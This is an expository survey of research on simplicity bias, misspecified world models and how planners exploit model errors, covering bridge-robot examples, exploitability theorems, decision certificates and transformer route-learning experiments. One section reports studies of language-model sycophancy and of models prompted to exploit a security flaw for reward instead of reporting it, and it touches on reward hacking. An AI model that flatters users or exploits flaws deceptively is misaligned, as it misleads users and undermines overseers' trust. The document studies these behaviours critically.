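$$E[\sigma^2\mid\text{data}]+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(V[\beta\mid\text{data}]\;E[xx^{\top}]\bigr)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\beta$ the coefficients of the variables $x$ that the agent considers relevant, and $V$ the agent's remaining uncertainty about those coefficients. If the variables are independent and have unit variance, the trace is just the sum of the coefficients' variances. An agent that leaves out a relevant variable mistakes its effect for noise, which raises the estimate of $\sigma^2$. But it also has one coefficient fewer to be uncertain about.

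Montiel Olea and colleagues describe Dr. A, who thinks only one variable matters, and Dr. B, who correctly considers all 100. After five observations, Dr. A has a fair idea of her one coefficient while Dr. B has learned little about her 100, so Dr. A is more confident and wins the auction. With more data, Dr. A notices her predictions are poor and raises her estimate of the noise, and Dr. B eventually overtakes her.

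In a simulation, five of six variables affected $y$, and there was one agent for each of the 63 possible sets of variables. With very few observations, the winning models usually had too few variables. Larger models won more often as the number of observations rose towards 50. The true model won increasingly often, but the model that also included the irrelevant sixth variable kept winning a steady share of the time. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that a model which omits a relevant variable never wins in the limit of large samples.

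However, this holds only if the agents have to estimate the noise. If they all take $\sigma^2$ as known, then for any model and any dataset there is a smaller model whose owner is more confident. Dr. A would keep winning however much data she saw. Her errors would be larger than the noise she assumed, but she would never reconsider that figure because she is a Bayesian who is certain of it. An engineer who copies the noise level from a sensor's data sheet risks the same mistake.

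The reassuring result for large samples is also about average error, so it offers little protection against rare cases. Suppose an omitted variable shifts $y$ by three standard deviations of the noise, but only on one day in 1,000. Leaving it out raises the estimate of $\sigma^2$ by less than 1 per cent. The agent will therefore be almost as confident as if the variable had no effect, even on the day when it shifts $y$.

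### Shortcuts in neural networks

Ordinary training tends to produce neural networks that follow simple rules, even though engineers do not usually build in a preference for them. This is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested it with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Images in one class paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart.

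When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the test images, the trained networks did no better than guessing. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the networks' outputs barely changed. So the networks had learned only the digits and would be just as confident if the photograph contradicted the digit. In artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy and more complex features allowed 100 per cent. Combining several networks did not reliably fix this, presumably because they all preferred the same feature. The researchers only conjectured that the same happens in ordinary datasets.

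*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects similar failures from practice and defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia based on how common it was there.

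Standard tests miss such shortcuts because they use data similar to the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It passed every test that kept this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the pattern changed. Geirhos and colleagues argue that much larger datasets still contain shortcuts, since cows mostly stand on grass in large photo collections too.

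Most of this early evidence came from artificial or partly artificial data, where it is easy to say what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and defined simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. More recent work still treats the bias as real, though not always as harmful. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes it as limiting how well networks generalise to unfamiliar data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines how its role differs between kinds of image task, after earlier work found that a simplicity prior improved performance on them.

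Marty and colleagues ran the most direct test of the description-length argument. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while its shape was reliable but took longer to learn. The researchers estimated each clue's description length from the extra prediction errors a network makes while learning it, then calculated how much data would make shape the better choice. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on shape. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

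In one case in these experiments, the preference for simple rules helped protect the networks from an unreliable one. Some images carried small watermarks that revealed their source, which helped to predict the label. Using the watermarks required memorising many arbitrary patterns, so networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape instead. Adding data had first removed a different unreliable rule, but adding still more made the networks switch to the watermarks, which would fail on images from a new source.

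These experiments are good evidence that networks trade complexity against accuracy roughly as MDL predicts, at least when the clues are as cleanly separated as they were here. They are weaker evidence about the bridge, because none of them included a rare case with a large loss.

### What simplicity is good for

A learner with no preference for simplicity has a worse problem. *Preferring Simplicity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2009) gives the example of two commuters who check whether a bus is running in successive 12-hour periods and observe no, yes, no, yes, no, yes. Sally concludes that it runs every other period. Lisa, who cares only about fit, picks the theory that the pattern follows the binary digits of 43/128. This theory also fits perfectly, but it predicts that the bus will run in the next period and then not for at least five more. Endlessly many such theories fit the data equally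 well, so Lisa can't use the data to choose between them.

Complex false models can extrapolate as badly as simple ones, and as confidently. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 fits repeated doubling, but Gilboa and Samuelson give a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits it exactly and continues with 7. The polynomial's tenth term is −878, while doubling gives 512.

Gilboa and Samuelson prove that, in the long run, a preference for simplicity does at least as well as choosing theories by fit alone, and sometimes better. A learner that tries theories roughly in order of simplicity will eliminate the false ones and eventually reach the truth, unless the world is a "simplicity trap", a process that keeps contradicting the predictions of anyone who prefers simple theories. When the data are noisy, the learner should often choose a simpler theory over one that fits better. However, their learner gains one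 point for each correct prediction and only its long-run average counts, so no single mistake can ruin it, and a mistake made once in 1,000 predictions hardly matters.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson defend simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. They show that, under certain conditions, a scientist who always prefers the simplest theory compatible with the evidence changes theories as few times as possible in the worst case. A scientist who starts with a complex theory may have to switch to a simple one when the expected complications don't appear, then return to more complex ones when they do. But the theorem counts only how often the scientist changes theories, so a change prompted by a bridge collapse counts the same as any other. The theorem also sets no limit on how long evidence of a complication can take to appear.

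Some simple theories do hold far beyond the data they were based on. Newton's law of gravitation covers tides, planetary orbits and falling objects (although a network that predicts orbits well has not necessarily learned the law). The law became trustworthy because it worked in such different situations, which is roughly the test Steinhardt proposes. A rule that has fitted 10,000 dry crossings is just as simple, but it has not been tested that widely.

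An agent also needs to know what will happen if it acts differently from before. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson note that the number of ashtrays in an area may predict its cancer rate very well, but a government can learn little from it about what banning ashtrays would do.

### Simplicity and human preferences

Sometimes two hypotheses agree on every possible observation and differ only on the question we want answered. More data can't help, so the learner has to choose the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for a machine that watches people to work out what they want. Someone who keeps pressing the snooze button may prefer to sleep, or may want to get up but be bad at doing so.

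Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function $R$, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour, so that the behaviour is $p(R)$. Even if a machine has a complete description of how the person will behave in every situation, many pairs of $p$ and $R$ fit that behaviour. The person may want nothing and simply behave this way, or may want to do exactly what they do and be perfectly rational about it. Each of these accounts is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with human goals and biases, should be longer, so a simplicity prior would favour an absurd one. Reversing the signs of both $p$ and $R$ also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so someone who pursues their goals fairly well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them terribly. Mindermann and Armstrong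 conclude that the machine needs assumptions about human rationality that it cannot get from observation.

One objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could also divide the history of the universe absurdly, into an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Moreover, the realistic account could be complex and still be no more complex than the alternatives. People have complicated brains, and real goals combined with real biases might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. In defence of the original argument, the realistic account also specifies which habits are mistakes, and this must take extra bits if there is no short way to work it out from the behaviour.

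The objection weakens the claim that absurd accounts are simpler, which Mindermann and Armstrong support only informally, but it deals less well with the reversed signs. Suppose reversing them takes 5 extra bits. A simplicity prior then favours the right account over its opposite by 32 to 1, so the opposite goals have a probability of about 3 per cent if these are the only two candidates. Observing behaviour can't reduce this probability, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. A physicist can ignore a law with a pointless double negation, since it doesn't change the predictions. But a machine that took $R$ from the reversed pair and pursued it would be working against the person.

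### When the simpler false model does more harm

Simplicity is not dangerous in itself. "The bridge always collapses" is as short as "the bridge is always safe", and a robot that believed it would lose nothing on a bridge that is not worth crossing. The optimistic rule wins because most crossings are safe. (If the rare event were a large gain, the short rule would be too pessimistic, and the robot would miss the gain by staying at home.)

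In the icy bridge example, where each accident carries a penalty of 500, the robot with a simple model has a single hazard estimate and crosses in all weather. A robot with a more complex model keeps a separate estimate for each of 1,000 combinations of temperature, load and time of day. Its model is also false, because its temperature bands do not quite match the freezing point. It initially treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so its estimate after $n$ safe crossings in a given combination is $1/(n+2)$. For a cold combination that it has never tried, the estimate is one half, so it stays at home.

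The complex model does better here because it is very uncertain where it has no data, and because the robot can stay at home when in doubt. If the robot had to cross regardless, the extra uncertainty would not help. But the robot needs data from about 500 safe crossings for each combination of conditions before it will use the bridge, or half a million crossings in all, and it cannot collect that data itself while it stays at home. On a bridge where ice made no difference and accidents never happened, the simple model would be much better.

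A simple false model is worse than a complex false one when its errors fall in rare, harmful situations, the complex model is less certain there, and the agent has a safe alternative. The complex model loses its advantage if it is equally confident, like the polynomial that predicted −878 or the networks that relied on watermarks. Judging which of two models is safer therefore requires comparing what they predict, and how confidently, in situations where a mistake would do harm, rather than counting their parameters.

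## Theory of planning: how a small model error becomes a large loss

A planner uses its world model repeatedly, predicting the result of a first action, then the result of a second action from there, and adding up the rewards along the way. It does this for many possible plans and acts on the one with the highest total. An error that hardly matters in a single prediction can grow over a long plan, and choosing the highest total can favour plans that contain the error.

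### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) relies on a tight version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets the rewards right, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\;h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

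where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward in the real world and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the same quantity in the model. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks them at every step. The effective horizon $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that still matter, so $\gamma=0.99$ gives a horizon of 100. The last symbol, $\delta$, is the model's largest transition error. For each state and action, one finds the set of next states whose probability the model misjudges most, and $\delta$ is the biggest such misjudgement anywhere.

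As long as $h\delta$ is small, the bound is about $h^2\delta$, so doubling the horizon quadruples it. A longer plan has more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error can reduce the reward at more later steps.

Some simple worlds reach the bound exactly. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it is working, and each step has a 0.001 probability of breaking it permanently. Its model leaves out breakdowns, so the model's next-step prediction is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

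| Effective horizon | Total reward in the model | True total | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

### Error where the policy goes

Because $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions, one bad prediction about one rare state can make the bound useless, even for a policy that never goes there. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give an exact formula for plans of $H$ steps:

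$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E_{\pi,t}\Bigl[\,r-\hat r+(P-\hat P)\hat V_{t+1}\Bigr]$$

Here $r$ and $\hat r$ are the true and predicted rewards, $P$ and $\hat P$ are the true and predicted transition probabilities, and $\hat V_{t+1}$ is the remaining reward that the model predicts after the next step. The term $(P-\hat P)\hat V_{t+1}$ is the average of $\hat V_{t+1}$ over the true next-state distribution minus its average over the predicted one. The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy produces at step $t$ in the real environment.

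The delivery robot's first bridge shows how the stakes affect the result of this formula. The robot's model estimated the chance of an accident at one in a million instead of one in 1,000, an error of 0.000999. An accident is 5,000 worse than a safe crossing, so the model overrates each crossing by $0.000999\times5{,}000=4.995$, which is the gap between the forecast of +0.995 and the true mean of −4.

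The formula also shows why a small average error on past data is not enough. Suppose a company's robots took a mountain road on one in 1,000 past trips. One trip in ten on this road ends in an accident, but the model predicts none. Averaged over all past trips, the model's error is 0.0001. If a planner then sends every robot over this road because it is shorter, the average error rises to 0.1, although neither the road nor the model has changed. Testing the model on new trips chosen by the old policy would not have revealed the problem, since those trips rarely use the road either.

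### The optimizer's curse

The model's error caused this change of route. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes, and its model is exactly right about 999 of them, which are worth between 0 and 0.9. The remaining route, which crosses the dangerous bridge, has a true value of −4, but the model values it at 0.995. Someone picking routes at random would choose this one once in 1,000 tries on average, but the planner chooses it every time because the error makes it look best.

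Milder errors produce the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose that 100 routes are all worth 0, and that the model's forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the route with the highest forecast, and that forecast is about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 routes it is 3.2, and with a million it is 4.9. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than forecast even if no individual forecast is biased, and the gap grows as the planner considers more options.

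Searching can still be worthwhile. If the true values of the routes vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 100 routes has an average forecast of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8, which is half the forecast but much better than a random route. Given the size of its errors, the planner could halve all its forecasts. This would remove the average overestimate, but the same route would still rank first. To choose better, the planner needs information about which forecasts are doubtful, and a confidently wrong model doesn't provide it.

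### Exploitable models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the idea of model exploitation into a definition. A model $\hat T$ and the true transitions $T$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

This means that $\pi$ is really better but $\pi'$ looks better in the model. The robot's bridge fits this definition, where $\pi$ is staying at home and $\pi'$ is crossing.

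The paper's main theorem is that on a large enough set of policies, a model that ranks even one pair of policies differently from reality is exploitable, unless all the policies have equal value in the model or all have equal value in the real world. A set is large enough if it contains some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. The set of all randomised policies is large enough. So is the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so discarding the obviously bad policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

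The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the true value and lowers the value in the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no such change exists, the two values always rise and fall together in that region of policies. Because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the model ranks them all correctly.

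The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the reversal can be tiny and can involve policies that nobody would use. Suppose a robot chooses between two bridges, and the northern one is better by 2 on Mondays and by 1 on Tuesdays. Its model puts these advantages at 2 and 1.1. The best policy, in the model and in reality, is always to go north. Now compare two other policies. The first goes north half the time on both days, and the second goes north 44.8 per cent of the time on Mondays and 60 per cent on Tuesdays. The first is really better by 0.004, but the model ranks the second higher by 0.006. The model is therefore exploitable, even though a planner that relied on it would lose nothing. The theorem rules out a model that ranks policies imperfectly yet never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but the paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for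 safety.

### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward if it scores well on the reward function its designers wrote but badly on the one they meant. Skalse and colleagues defined this in 2022 with the same two inequalities, except that the rewards differ and the transitions are the same.

For every case of exploitation, one can construct a wrong reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies when both are run in the real world. The robot that counted an accident as a loss of 5 instead of 5,000 was an example, since it crossed exactly as often as the robot with the false hazard. The reverse is not true. If the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward function can favour the wrong button, but no mistake about what happens next can change any policy's value.

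The mathematics also differs, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, so the proofs about reward hacking don't carry over. Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list of policies, apart from a degenerate case, there is always some imperfect reward function that never reverses the order of two policies. The new paper shows that transition models have no such general guarantee. Its counterexample has three policies. One always earns the full reward, one never earns anything, and one falls in between whatever the transitions are. Every transition model therefore ranks them correctly. The guarantee fails there only because no imperfect ranking is possible, so the counterexample isn't very worrying. It is still unknown whether finite lists are usually safe.

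### A safe horizon

To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, the paper calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if both inequalities hold by more than $\varepsilon$. For this to happen, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. The simulation lemma limits each error, so no such reversal can occur if the lemma's bound is at most $\varepsilon$. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon:

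$$H=\tfrac12\left(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right)$$

With a transition error $\delta$ of 0.001 and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 1, the largest reward available in a single step, the planner can safely look about 33 steps ahead. A model ten times more accurate extends this to 101 steps, about three times as far. The paper also gives a rougher rule that horizons below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ are safe.

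These figures assume rewards between 0 and 1, so other rewards have to be rescaled. The bridge robot's rewards span 5,000, so a tolerance of 1 becomes $\varepsilon=0.0002$. With the same transition error of about 0.001, the safe horizon is 1.2 steps. So when a rare accident carries a very large penalty, this guarantee allows almost no planning, even with a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The formula describes the worst model with a given error. A particular model may be safe for much longer, but one would have to know where its errors are to show this.

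### A reversal between two actions

Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse a planner's ranking of its actions. For example, suppose action A wins a prize with probability $0.5+\varepsilon/2$ and action B wins it with probability 0.5. If the model is right about B but underestimates A's probability by $\varepsilon$, it gives A a probability of $0.5-\varepsilon/2$. The planner then chooses B and loses $\varepsilon/2$ of the prize on average.

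With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the loss is a negligible 0.0005 per choice for a prize of 1, but 5 per choice for a prize of 10,000. In a single choice like this, the average loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the gap between the best and the worst outcome. Small errors that reverse the planner's choice therefore cause large losses mainly when the stakes on an improbable outcome are high, or when the planner makes the same choice repeatedly.

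Zhu and colleagues also prove that a model can value every policy exactly even when its transition error is as large as possible. The model may, for example, be completely wrong about which railing a gull will sit on. A user therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether to trust a decision, and Zhu and colleagues' method certifies individual decisions instead of the model.

### What the certificates guarantee

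A certificate compares a proposed policy with a reference, such as what the agent does now. It rests on the margin

$$T=S-B-\xi$$

where $S$ is the proposal's estimated advantage in the model, $B$ is a bound on how much the model's errors could distort that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for error in the estimate, for example because the planner ran only a limited number of simulations. The agent adopts the proposal only if $T$ is positive. If the advantage looks promising but $T$ is not positive, the agent keeps its present behaviour and gathers evidence about this particular comparison. A proposal that fails the test may still be a good one.

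If $B$ and $\xi$ are valid, an accepted proposal is better on average. Zhu and colleagues extend this result to agents that replan at every step. The guarantee covers only expected reward, so an accident can still happen on any given day.

One way to set $B$ is from earlier comparisons whose true outcome is known, making it large enough that the distortion in a new comparison exceeds it with a probability of at most, say, 5 per cent. The earlier comparisons must be representative of the new one, so comparisons made in dry weather can't be used to set $B$ for ice. The 5 per cent is also a share of all proposals, not of the accepted ones. If the agent accepts only one proposal in 20, every accepted proposal could be harmful without breaking the guarantee.

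The other way is to try every action in every state many times. The resulting certificate holds for any number of later comparisons, including ones the agent chose after seeing the data. But the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the advantage to be certified, as a fraction of the largest total at stake. In a two-step version of the bridge with three states (at home, safely across and after an accident) and two actions, certifying at 95 per cent confidence that staying at home is better by 4 would take about 100 million trials of each action in each state, according to the paper's general sufficient condition. The learner that weighed a 20-bit clause about the hazard needed about 2,350 crossings. The certificate requires so many more trials because it protects against every possible error in the transition probabilities, without using the fact that accidents are rare.

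Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on benchmarks in which a language model has to call the right software function with the right arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, completed 63 per cent of the tasks on its own, 51 per cent when it always followed its world model and 92 per cent with the certification rule. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 74, 51 and 92 per cent. This is good evidence that always following a world model can be worse than having none. We can't tell from average success rates whether the rule prevents rare and costly failures.

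Another of their theorems shows that when an agent does badly, an observer often cannot tell whether the fault lies in its world model or its decision-making, no matter how many episodes the observer watches. The model may be exactly right about everything the agent does and wrong only about actions it never tries.

### Actions that keep a false model alive

An agent that never tries an action gets no data about it, and so its own behaviour can protect a false belief. Economists describe this with Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016 and that Xu and colleagues apply to AI systems. Suppose an agent takes each action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$. The hypotheses that fit its data best in the long run are

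$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_a\pi(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\bigr)$$

where $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ is the true distribution of the consequences of $a$, and $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ is the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. As in Berk's theorem, the learner ends up with the least wrong hypotheses, but now the agent's own actions determine which errors count. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if an agent that always takes it can hold a belief, drawn only from the hypotheses that fit best, under which this same action is the best choice.

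Suppose the robot considers a new bridge where the true chance of an accident is one in 10,000, so that each crossing is worth +0.5 on average. The robot first watches 1,000 crossings by others, and one ends in an accident (the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent). If the robot started out treating every accident rate as equally likely, it now estimates the rate at $2/1{,}002$, or about one in 500. It therefore expects to lose about 9 per crossing, so it stays at home.

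The estimate would fall below the break-even point of one in 5,000 only after about 9,000 more safe crossings. The robot stays at home, so if nobody else crosses, it will never see them. Each day it correctly predicts that staying at home will yield 0, so no observation ever contradicts its model, and it gives up 0.5 a day indefinitely. Its family of hypotheses contains the truth, but it lacks the data to identify it.

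If the early sample had been too favourable instead, the robot would have crossed the bridge and, provided it survived the accidents, gathered evidence against its belief. An overly cautious robot does not cross, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct it. The same problem affects beliefs about any alternative that the agent never tries. For example, a robot that wrongly thinks the ferry sinks every week will keep using a dangerous bridge, because it never takes the ferry and so never discovers its mistake.

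A misspecified model makes the trap harder to leave. Xu and colleagues consider sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their agent can agree with the user or correct them. It assumes that if agreeing earns approval with probability $\theta$, correcting earns it with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent users who often approve of both.

Suppose that users really approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections. An agent that always agrees learns $\theta=0.6$, which predicts its own results perfectly. It concludes that corrections would earn approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it continues to agree. Occasional experiments don't help. If it corrects the user in one answer out of ten, the best-fitting value is

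$$\theta=0.9\times0.6+0.1\times(1-0.9)=0.55$$

and agreeing still looks better, although nine out of ten of its corrections met with approval. The agent has to correct users more than one time in five before its belief tips over.

If users approve of each kind of answer less than half the time, the agent never settles on one. After a run of either agreements or corrections, it concludes that the other kind is better. An agent that could estimate the two approval probabilities separately would pick the kind with the higher one.

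### Tests on language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat. The model either agreed with the user or corrected them, then received a score of 0 or 1. The researchers kept the probabilities of these scores fixed within each run and varied them between runs. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise the score and a record of the last ten rounds, so any learning took place within the prompt, without changes to the model's weights. Each run lasted 50 rounds.

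The results matched the predicted pattern. The models corrected the user when corrections scored well over half the time and agreements scored less. When both kinds of answer usually scored, their behaviour varied widely between runs. When both usually failed, the models switched back and forth.

Xu and colleagues take this as proof that standard theories, in which agents have correct models of the world, cannot explain the behaviour. But a much simpler habit, repeating an answer after a success and changing it after a failure, would produce much the same pattern. An agent with this habit would also settle down when most answers succeed and switch constantly when few do. It needs no world model, let alone one that confuses approval with agreement. The experiment didn't separate these explanations, and the simple habit is quite plausible for an agent with a memory of ten noisy rounds.

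The second experiment was about deception. The model could report a security flaw for a sure reward of 10, or exploit it for 100 if it escaped detection and −100 if it was caught. Exploiting pays only if the probability of being caught is below

$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)}=0.45$$

According to the theory, an agent whose risk estimate cannot exceed 10 per cent will keep exploiting the flaw whatever happens. If the true risk is 90 per cent, failures raise its estimate only to 10 per cent, so it still expects to gain 80 per attempt but loses 80 on average. The models in the "overconfident" group did behave like this, exploiting the flaw almost every time even when they were certain to be caught.

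However, they were following their prompts, which described the model as a hacker who estimates the risk at less than 10 per cent and should "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The "pessimistic" models, which almost never exploited the flaw, were told to put the risk above 90 per cent and to treat safety as their highest priority, which changes their goal as well as their belief. A third group was told to keep its estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. It exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but did not stop completely above 45 per cent. These results show that language models can play an agent with a fixed false belief, but they are very weak evidence that models hold such beliefs without being told to.

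Xu and colleagues also claim that deception depends on the structure of an agent's beliefs rather than on the size of the penalty. But their own formula implies that the penalty matters too. Raising the penalty for being caught from 100 to 1,000 would lower the threshold from 0.45 to 0.08. An agent that can believe in a risk of 10 per cent would then expect to do worse by exploiting. The experiment varied only the probability of being caught, so it could not have detected the penalty's effect.

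One proposed remedy is to build agents that cannot form overly optimistic beliefs about unsafe actions. This makes sense for actions that are never acceptable, such as deception. For ordinary risks, it makes the agent too cautious, because an agent that cannot believe a bridge is safe will also avoid bridges that are safe.

### What broad competence rules out

All the trapped agents above had a single task. An agent that succeeds at many tasks can hold fewer false beliefs, because some of those tasks will require actions it would otherwise avoid. This is the practical meaning of the theorem by Richens and colleagues that competence at many goals requires an approximately correct world model. A robot that reliably carries out orders such as "cross the bridge five times, then report to the depot", and chooses well between such orders, cannot be badly wrong about the bridge.

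The goals must have several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next state with a policy that gives no information about the transition probabilities.

The theorem's bound on the model's error also depends on the agent's worst performance. It is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-f}$, where $f$ is the agent's highest failure rate, relative to the best possible agent, on any of the goals the theorem covers. For a transition with a true probability of one half and goals of up to 201 steps, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent always does as well as the best possible one. If $f$ is 90 per cent, the error is at most 0.16, so even a poor agent has to know the probability fairly well. At 99 per cent the bound is 0.5, which permits almost any estimate. If the agent fails completely on even one of these goals, $f$ is 1 and the theorem gives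 no bound.

The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, so failures on other goals don't matter. But complete failure on a few goals is realistic, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens then. They trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals at every length tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still extract a fairly accurate world model from the agents' policies. Its average error was lower when the agents handled longer goals well on average, and it fell at about the rate that the theorem gives for agents without such failures.

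One confident mistake barely changes the average error. A world of this size has 100 combinations of state and action, each with 20 possible next states. If the extracted model confidently predicted the wrong next state for one combination, the average error would rise by only 0.001. The experiment therefore supports the view that generally competent agents have generally accurate models, but it doesn't show that those models are accurate about the transitions behind the goals at which the agents fail. If a rare situation decides the outcome of only a few goals, those may be the goals at which the agents fail.

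## Experiments in artificial worlds whose rules are known

Researchers who build a world know its rules, so they can check a learned model against them even in situations that rarely occur. They can also change one thing, such as how often a certain event appears in the training data, and see whether the model's errors change with it. These experiments provide good evidence about causes, but little evidence about how large the same effect is in a commercial model, which is trained on much of the internet and is far larger than most of the networks tested.

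### Legal moves without a board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which moves each state allows. Researchers usually tested a network in such a world by checking whether its top prediction for the next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network has recovered the rules completely if it is right about every next move after every possible history. However, a network that is right almost every time may have recovered none of them.

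One example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. A move is legal if its column still has room. A predictor that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever the previous moves, contains no information about the board. But if the board has 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, and the share of states without a full column is $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3 per cent. In all of those states, every move the predictor can choose is legal.

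Two boards with the same open columns allow the same next moves, so a test of single moves can't tell them apart, but a test of longer sequences can. If the third column has room for four more discs on one board and ten on the other, dropping five discs there is legal only on the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two distinct states, at least one sequence is legal from only one of them, but it may be hard to find. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest such sequence has four moves, while about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards.

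Vafa and colleagues built two metrics on this idea. The compression metric checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction metric uses two histories that lead to different states and looks at continuations that are allowed after one but not the other. Its recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after the one history and rejects after the other. Its precision is the share of the continuations the model treats as distinguishing that really are. The predictor that ignores the board scores perfectly on compression and zero on distinction recall because it treats all histories alike.

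### A map of Manhattan

The researchers then used public records of taxi trips to generate routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. They trained one on shortest routes, another on near-shortest routes (the shortest after random changes to street lengths) and a third on random walks.

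All three networks did very well on the usual test. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of trips between new pairs of places. Their compression scores were much worse, at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of 1. Distinction recall was 0.20 and 0.24 for the two networks trained on efficient routes, and 1.00 for the one trained on random walks.

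Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes, using an algorithm that added a false street only when a route required it. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To test whether occasional mistakes in following a correct map could explain this, they took routes from the true map, added random errors at the same rate as the network's, and reconstructed a map from those. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did.

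Then came the detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let it carry on to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Near-shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
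| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

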